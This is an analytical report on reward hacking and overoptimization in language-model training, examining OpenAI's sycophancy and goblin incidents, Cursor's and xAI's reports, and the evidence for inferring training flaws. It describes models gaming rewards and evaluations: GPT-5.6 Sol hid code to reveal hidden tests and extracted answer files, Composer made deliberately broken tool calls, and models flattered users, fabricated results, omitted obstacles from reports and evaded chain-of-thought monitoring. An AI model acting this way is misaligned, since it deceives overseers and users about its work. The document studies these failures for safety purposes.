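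Some failures are hard to trace to a source because a modern model learns from many rewards, and its supervised data may include answers that an earlier model wrote. Tracing a bad habit is often possible with one reward model and one training stage. OpenAI found that Astra became better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning didn't cause this, and quite confident that changes to the architecture didn't either, but it is still looking for the cause. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic has told investors it may not fully understand why its models sometimes behave as they do.

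This difficulty is a good reason for a laboratory not to publish a firm diagnosis, but a weaker reason not to publish the symptoms. OpenAI published the trend in Astra's control over its reasoning before the company could explain it. Developers can also see that quality has fallen while the reward has risen, even if they don't know which part of the reward is at fault.

Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage that NDTV quotes, Anthropic warns that its models' misbehaviour could bring regulatory scrutiny, litigation and reputational harm "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm".

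Anthropic drew criticism by reporting the chain-of-thought errors. Redwood Research wrote that they demonstrated "inadequate processes". But publishing detailed evidence can win back some trust. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

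The cards are full of embarrassing results, so embarrassment alone can't explain why laboratories publish so little about reward failures in training. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its next models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

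Publishing failures in training may carry a greater legal risk than publishing bad test results. When a released model causes harm, a company can argue that it didn't foresee the problem. That argument is harder to make if the company has published evidence that the same behaviour appeared in training months before release. None of these companies has given this as its reason, but it would explain why they are so much more open about the finished model than about its training.

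### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI ask for more documentation than they did in 2022, but mostly not for a public account of rewards.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring laboratories to disclose reward failures. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of their training methods and "what the model is designed to optimise for", which includes rewards, but they have to show it only to regulators who request it. The summary they must publish covers the content they trained on. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents, but the Act defines these by the harm they cause, so a flaw that a laboratory catches in training would not normally count.

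California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. It doesn't require disclosures about rewards, and it lets developers redact trade secrets. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A policy that learned to cheat could conceivably meet that definition, but one that learned to flatter or pad its answers could not.

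New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the California law closely. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might examine training records, but the accord can't oblige a company to publish them.

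Legal duties seem to affect what companies disclose. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research in the company's safety policy. The next day, according to Mowshowitz, it updated its share-sale filing to say it had determined that the threshold was met, based on the progress it expected from future models. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such filings. The two documents may address different questions, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress, but only readers of the filing learned that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

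Regulators may therefore learn more about training rewards than the public does. Companies already keep fuller records than they publish. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) links to a redacted copy of the company's August 2026 risk report.

### Which failures become public

The two best-known accounts of a reward going wrong at a leading laboratory are from OpenAI, and both followed complaints. In one, users objected to a version of ChatGPT that flattered them. In the other, according to the news site The Deep Feed (2026), users and employees noticed the models' frequent mentions of goblins before OpenAI published its explanation.

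The public record is distorted when companies mainly explain failures that people have already noticed. Suppose a laboratory has 20 reward failures in a year, users notice three, and the laboratory explains those three and one other. The public sees four failures, most of them obvious quirks of style, and may conclude that reward failures are rare and slightly comic. A second laboratory with 40 failures that users never notice might disclose only two and appear to have the better record.

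Users are good at spotting an odd word or a sudden change in tone, but much worse at spotting confident invented details like those the policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* learned to produce. They cannot notice that a model is less capable than it would have been with a better reward, because nobody outside the laboratory has seen the better model. Users are therefore least likely to complain about overoptimization that limits a model's capability without making it less safe.

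The chain-of-thought errors are an exception, because users could not have detected them. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' reasoning, so an accidental breach was easy to recognize and describe. No leading laboratory appears to have made a comparable public commitment to limit how far a policy's reward rises after independent measures of quality stop improving. Without one, a laboratory that stops a run at its best checkpoint has broken no rule and has no obvious incident to report.

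### What silence is evidence of

A laboratory that had solved overoptimization would want to keep its method from competitors, and one that was struggling with it would want to avoid bad publicity. Silence is therefore about equally likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence for either.

Suppose a laboratory that had the problem under control would stay silent 95% of the time, and one that did not would stay silent 85% of the time, because users would occasionally force it to explain a failure. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after hearing nothing, put the chance that the problem is under control at about 53%. The figures are invented, but silence would barely change the estimate for any two probabilities this close together.

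Outsiders could infer more from silence if laboratories normally published their results. If 60% of laboratories with the problem under control published curves of reward against independently judged quality, and only 10% of the others did, a laboratory's silence would lower the same person's estimate that it had the problem under control from 50% to about 31%. A legal duty to publish such curves would have a similar effect, even if some companies found ways around it.

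What laboratories say is better evidence than what they leave out, particularly when it goes against their interests. Anthropic gains little commercially from writing that its industry has no general solution to reward hacking, so the statement deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI's claim that better grading helped align Astra deserves less weight, because it makes the product look good and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the grading.

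## Two documented cases at OpenAI: sycophancy and goblins

OpenAI has published two explanations that trace a fault in its released models to particular rewards. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. A year later, the company explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, training rewarded unintended behavior. It is harder to tell whether either reward was over-optimized, because OpenAI published no curves of reward against independently measured quality.

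### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers test many small changes to the model's training separately, then combine them into one update. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns.

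The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

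An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.4, while a signal that favours agreement scores them at 0.5 and 1.0. Three separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to the agreement signal.

| Changes adopted | Weight on the primary signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
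| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

If an engineer tests any one change alone, the frank answer still scores well ahead of the flattering one. With all three changes together, training favours flattery, even though both signals score every answer the same as before.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said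 that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

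The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among its A/B metrics. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Anthropic's 2022 check with two reward models had a similar weakness. The staff who read the outputs gave a more independent judgment, and Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over them.

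OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

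The restored version, from late March, also flattered its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The March version apparently predates the new thumbs signal, so that signal probably made an existing tendency worse. But OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from thumbs feedback as part of how the company normally shapes its models, so older versions may have used the same data in another form.

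### What OpenAI changed

In that earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term user satisfaction more weight. It also promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It did not say whether it would drop the thumbs signal.

The longer account, published on 2 May, is mostly about testing. OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

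These changes seem to have helped. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). But many users disliked the new model's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and, in October, promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. That month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer who corrects a reward for flattery may lose some of the user approval that the flattery earned.

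### Badly weighted or over-optimized

OpenAI mainly attributes the sycophancy to giving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much weight relative to other measures of quality. The ratings measured roughly what they were meant to measure, which was whether users liked an answer when they read it.

Weighting and overoptimization are compatible explanations. The weights determine which answer earns the higher reward, and the amount of optimization determines how far the policy moves towards it. In the invented example with all three changes, the flattering answer's reward is only 0.06 higher. Under the KL-penalty formula, optimal training with a penalty weight of 0.02 would multiply the odds of flattery by e³, or about 20. With the same flawed reward, a penalty weight of 0.2 would multiply them by only 1.35.

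To tell whether the model was overoptimized or the reward was wrong from the start, OpenAI would need to test checkpoints from throughout the run for sycophancy. If early checkpoints were better than the old model and later ones worse, training continued too long. If the model became more flattering and less frank from the beginning, the reward was wrong at any amount of training. OpenAI may have run this test, but it published only the explanation about combined signals.

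The fault made the model less safe. OpenAI withdrew the model and said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so these cases can't be attributed to it alone, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. The cases are more relevant to the March version, which stayed in use through the summer.

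There is no sign that the reward capped HH's capability. HH was one of the few candidates with the best intelligence and safety scores. The flaw did do indirect harm, because each update contained everything the model had learned, so OpenAI couldn't remove the flattery without also giving up whatever else HH did better. For the March version, it made the opposite choice and kept both the improvements and the flattery.

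### How the goblins spread

The overuse of "goblin" built up over several models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

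Creature words increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)).

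The prompt could have explained some of this difference, since an instruction to be playful may produce goblins regardless of the reward. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave answers with creature words a higher average score in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. If creature words had no effect on the reward, the figure should have been closer to half. OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, so readers can't tell how strongly the reward favored creature words.

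OpenAI then tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If mentions of goblins had doubled from 40 to 80 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might have doubled from about 0.5 to 1 per 10,000 other answers. The word could therefore spread to every mode and still be concentrated in the Nerdy one.

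Reused outputs also spread the habit. Developers often include answers from existing models in the supervised fine-tuning data for the next one. Once the reward had made goblins more common, some of those answers mentioned them, and a model trained to imitate such answers becomes more likely to mention goblins itself. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

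OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, which should have immediately removed about two-thirds of the mentions. It also deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did despite never offering the Nerdy personality. The old reward or the reused answers could be responsible, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects. As a temporary fix, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

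### Whether the goblin reward was over-optimized

OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a scoring reward model or from a language-model judge with instructions. It was almost certainly a learned reward, because no hand-written program can check whether an answer is playful.

This case is closer to overoptimization than the GPT-4o update was. The thumbs signal measured users' approval fairly accurately, whereas the Nerdy reward had an error that the policy exploited more as training continued. But there is no measurement of whether Nerdy answers became worse overall. The model might have become a better playful mentor while also picking up an irritating word.

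Judging answers one at a time may also miss the problem. OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" can be charming, so a rater who read each answer separately might have been right to like it. The habit became irritating because it recurred across answers, and a reward that scores each answer separately cannot penalize that repetition. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties come from a model that reads many answers together, so they might have caught the habit during training.

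The goblins limited neither capability nor safety. Their spread is more worrying, because it suggests that a reward used in one mode can affect others. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong post, compares the case to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results. The post acknowledges that the catastrophic version adds autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources, which the goblins lacked. The comparison holds in that a narrow reward led to an unexpected shortcut. The evidence for spread is limited, though, because, as Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, OpenAI omits absolute rates and confidence intervals and doesn't say how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward or the reused data.

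Neither case shows that a flawed reward was what limited the capabilities of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI reported no comparison with a run that used a better reward.

### How long detection took

In the GPT-4o case, people noticed the fault before any metric showed it. The tone team objected before the launch, and the public convinced OpenAI of the problem within two days. There had been signs a month earlier, in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so a suitable test was possible well before OpenAI added one to its launch process.

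OpenAI took much longer to find the cause of the goblins, about four months from its first measurement in November. The diagnosis was probably quick, since OpenAI says that the Nerdy reward "stood out immediately" once Codex compared the outputs. Most of the delay came from deciding that the habit was worth investigating, and by then GPT-5.5 was in training. Users who ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a tool for automating computer tasks, joked about its goblins, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026). Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people had also found the instruction about creatures in Codex.

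The stronger checks that OpenAI promised in May 2025 might not have caught the goblin problem, because a sycophancy test measures only sycophancy and developers would not think to test for goblins until they had seen too many of them. The comparison that found the cause is more general. A developer could run it automatically on every reward, looking for words that raise the score of otherwise similar answers. This should catch verbal tics with fairly little compute. Flattery would be harder to catch because it has no fixed vocabulary, so another model would have to label the flattering answers.

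### Similar reports from Cursor and xAI

The closest first-hand account from another company comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Composer on the reactions of real users and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer exploited two faults in the reward. One was that Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because a discarded example couldn't earn a negative reward, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

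The other exploit was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward did not discourage asking too often, and the share of answers with edits started to fall sharply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both faults lay in the rules that turned users' behaviour into a reward, so they resemble the leaks in programmatic checks more than the errors of an over-optimized reward model. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes hacking harder to get away with, because users complain, and that a reward that truly captures what users want can only improve the model. GPT-4o's sycophancy shows that users' reactions don't always capture what they want. The argument is more convincing for code, where Cursor can observe whether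 a user keeps an edit, because flattery is less likely to get an edit kept than to earn a thumbs-up.

xAI's published numbers for Grok 4.1 resemble the GPT-4o case, but there is no explanation of the cause. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* reports that the model, released in November 2025, won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the previous version on live traffic. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI used reasoning models like Grok 4 as reward models to improve hard-to-measure qualities such as style and personality.

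One of xAI's sycophancy tests asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the rate of sycophantic answers on this test rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons first and 23% for the one that answers directly. xAI also reports that training the model to be less sycophantic works. The rate might have been higher still without that training, but xAI doesn't publish that comparison or explain the increase. The new style rewards and human feedback, which xAI also used, are both plausible causes.

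When xAI trained a later model, Grok 4.20, it used a language-model judge to look for harmful behaviour and lowered the reward when the judge found some. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate on the wrong-suggestion test fell to 3% or 4%, depending on the configuration. The model also validated users' delusions in 2% of audited scenarios, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1, an improvement xAI credits to its anti-sycophancy training. But another test gives the model the same question from users with opposite beliefs and counts how often its answers differ substantially. That rate was 36% for Grok 4 and 35% or 38% for Grok 4.20. The penalty may have made the model less likely to accept a wrong answer or a delusion without making it much less inclined to tell people what they already believe.

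## Inferring training problems from the behaviour of released models

OpenAI could trace its models' references to goblins to one reward because it had the reward, the training data and the intermediate models. Outsiders usually have only the finished model, so they infer causes from its behaviour. Chatbots often pad their answers and flatter users, and people commonly conclude that the developer must have over-optimized a reward model, but several other causes produce the same habits.

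### Weighing a signal

Suppose the hypothesis is that a policy exploited errors in a learned reward during training, enough to change the released model. A signal supports this hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds.

If someone initially thinks exploitation is 30% likely, their odds are 3 to 7. A signal that is twice as likely with exploitation as without it raises the odds to 6 to 7, or about 46%. A signal ten times as likely would raise the estimate to 81%, and one that is equally likely either way would leave it at 30%.

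Most public arguments that a released model was over-optimized cover only half of the likelihood ratio. For example, the claim that over-optimized models write long answers gives a reason to expect long answers after reward exploitation, but it leaves out how often models trained on a sound reward also write them. Every rival explanation for long answers raises that second probability and moves the ratio towards 1, which makes long answers weaker evidence of over-optimization.

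Signals also overlap. Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the 30% to 63%. But long answers and heavy formatting can both come from one style guide for the fine-tuning data, so someone who already knows about the first learns little from the second. And even certainty that a policy exploited its reward wouldn't show that the reward was a binding constraint, as the goblin example shows.

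### Length, formatting and stock phrases

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the average length of model outputs on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Reward models often overrate length, so exploiting them would produce this trend. But developers build reasoning models to write at length before answering, which probably explains much of their faster growth.

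Long answers can also be better. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), longer reports from research agents tended to score higher, partly because they covered more of the criteria. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words on questions that experts answered in 536. Length and accuracy rose together across models, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with only about 990 words. Much of the extra length was headings, background and undisputed legal elements. Such padding is equally consistent with an exploited reward and with fine-tuning on thorough example answers.

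A released model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) measured a median Gemini reply of 45 words through the API, 44 by voice and 404 in the text app. The app and the API may use different instructions or different models, so a user who complains that Gemini rambles may be describing how the app is set up rather than an effect of training.

Developers can also reverse a style quickly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly a model's answers show a trait relative to GPT-4o, which is set at zero. GPT-5's chat version scored 0.69 for bold and italic text and 0.23 for verbosity, while GPT-5.1's chat version scored −0.50 for bold and italic text and −0.85 for verbosity. OpenAI may have corrected a reward between the two releases, or just decided it wanted shorter, plainer answers. Either way, the length of a model's answers is partly its developer's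 choice.

Models also vary in how often they use em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays and counted the dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, GPT-5.4 used 1.43, and two Llama models used none. Eight essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. The base version of one Llama model used four in about 8,200 words, so Meta's tuning seems to have removed a tendency left by pretraining. Freeburg thinks the tendency comes from pretraining text full of Markdown, a markup language that uses dashes for lists and dividers, and that tuning then strengthens or weakens it. Freeburg calls this tuning "RLHF" but acknowledges that the label also covers fine-tuning data and other choices.

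*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the role of human preferences. Juzek and Ward had the base and tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 51.4 times. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of the words that tuning had made common. People chose that one 52.4% of the time.

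The paper reports the 52.4% preference for the wordier version as highly significant, but its figures support a weaker claim. The test against an even split treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. A second model allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its reported significance is for a comparison with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. In pairs featuring "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, the wordier version was chosen only 46.6% of the time.

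A preference that slight could still matter if it is real. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty weight of 0.02 would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 120. Training can therefore plausibly turn a weak preference into a strong tendency, but the experiment involved no training, so it can't show that this happened.

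Juzek and Ward attribute the change in vocabulary to preference training partly because they know of no evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes it. Later work makes that assumption doubtful. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the tuned models'. Differences in prompt format caused some of that gap, but a gap of 31 to 90 percentage points remained in three pairs of models given identical prompts.

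To locate the style, Anand and colleagues found a direction in each tuned model's internal activations that separated it from its base model, and removed that direction while the model wrote. They conclude that the removable part of the style is generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning. Their results support this for Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama, but in Olmo 3 removal worked better after the later stages in all five kinds of writing. Detectors still flagged 99% of the finished Tülu model's texts, so a weak effect at a late stage means only that the removal had stopped working, not that the style had faded. The experiment shows that post-training as a whole creates the style, but they say they can't attribute it to one ingredient.

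A released model's verbal habit may come from another developer's model. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked a stock construction in Mandarin. Models that companies offer through APIs used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of twelve open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including several with supervised or preference tuning, stayed below 0.5. Ordinary tuning alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the habit. Something in the commercial recipes might, or companies might be training on each other's outputs, which can pass a habit from a model whose reward favoured it to one whose reward did not.

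A new base model may now also learn from its pretraining text to overuse em dashes or certain words, before its developer applies any reward. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) warned that overused words become training data for later models. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that em dashes in press releases from US congressional offices stayed level through 2024 and then climbed in 2025, presumably because staff had started drafting with chatbots.

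### Sycophancy

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, with a base model and at least one tuned descendant in each family. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability the model gave each option.

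An ordinary sycophancy score mixes how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, in log-odds, with how much of that lead the suggestion removes. If a base model's answer leads by 1 and a suggestion removes 1.5, the model changes its answer. If a tuned model's answer leads by 3 and the same suggestion removes 2, the model keeps its answer, although the suggestion moved it more. Post-training made the tested models much more confident in their own answers, so a falling rate of changed answers can mean greater confidence without any less deference.

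Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable stranger's, so that part of sycophancy comes from pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every tuned checkpoint gave way more often than its base. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers.

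If preference training caused models to cave to users' objections, the tendency should first appear at that stage. In Tülu 3 it was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2 it grew at every stage, including the final one, when the Allen Institute for AI trained the model with verifiable rewards. Preference training for both models used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits no separate reward model but can still learn labelers' biases. Yao and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on single-letter answers, and they couldn't measure OLMo 2's base model in conversation. Even so, caving to a user's objection is poor evidence of an exploited reward, because supervised fine-tuning alone can produce it.

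Trends over time add little evidence about training problems. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models' sycophancy against their release dates. All the models supported what people told them more than they opposed it, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). Exploitation of reward models could have increased without showing in this trend if targeted anti-sycophancy training, such as xAI describes, offset its effect.

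### Lower scores after an update

A benchmark score can drop from one model version to the next for reasons other than reward overoptimization, even though the drop resembles the downward half of Gao and colleagues' curve. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked nine GPT models to state facts about 200 subjects and scored their accuracy and coverage. The combined score rose from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5, with dips at GPT-5 (0.232) and GPT-5.2 (0.284). Models with consecutive names may differ in size, pretraining data and default settings as well as in their rewards, and the study found that successive models also traded accuracy against coverage in different ways.

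Supervised data alone can cause a regression. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral added long reasoning examples to a chat model's fine-tuning data. The model's science and mathematics scores improved, but it began to backtrack and talk to itself in ordinary conversation. An outsider comparing versions would have seen better benchmark scores and worse chat, a pattern that a gamed reward might also produce.

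Early chatbots' refusals are a warning against inferring too much from behaviour, because people blamed them on "too much RLHF". Llama 2's chat models and Claude 2.1 both declined to explain how to kill a process on a computer, apparently reacting to the word "kill". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that blaming the training method is inaccurate. Meta and Anthropic had chosen how cautious the data should be, and system prompts also shaped the answers. Many chat products run separate safety filters as well, which can block a request before it reaches the model.

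A change to a test can lower a model's score even if the model has not changed. For example, OpenAI's deduction for long answers on HealthBench Professional lowered GPT-5.5's score.

A decline in behaviour within one open model's training is more informative. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared an Olmo model before and after preference training. After training, the model's rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts rose from 39.3% to 70.0%, and its answers became much longer. Pretraining, system prompts and product design can't explain these changes. The preference data may have favoured compliance in role-play, though, in which case the model learned the preferences in the data rather than exploiting a flaw in the training objective.

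### Approval that outruns other measures

On a preference leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A model that rises on the leaderboard without improving on other tests resembles a policy whose proxy reward rises without its gold reward. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a similar pattern outside leaderboards, as users preferred it to its predecessor even though it agreed with wrong suggestions more often.

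This pattern points to learned rewards more strongly than the others do, because raters' votes and reward models tend to share the same biases. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* attributes most of RLHF's apparent gain over supervised fine-tuning in chat to response length. If leaderboard voters also prefer longer responses, that gain would show up in the rankings.

A developer can get the same result even if its model never exploited a reward in training. If the developer prepares twenty versions and releases the one that voters like best, it has done best-of-n sampling with whole models. Part of the winner's lead will come from whatever voters overrate, even if all twenty training runs were sound. People may also have good reasons to prefer a more pleasant model that is no better at mathematics.

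### Cheating in evaluations

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
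|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle interval is very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

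METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for any public model in its standard set-up.

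These exploits look like what a policy would learn from exploitable programming environments, so they are evidence of gamed verifiers and hardly any evidence of problems with learned rewards. Other factors could also raise the measured rate of cheating. METR notes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. A more capable model also finds more loopholes, and METR could read this one's raw reasoning, which may have made its cheating easier to detect. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also admits to cases of "fabricating research results". A test suite would rarely reward an invented result, but a judge that couldn't check it might, so the fabrication fits a learned reward better than the exploits do.

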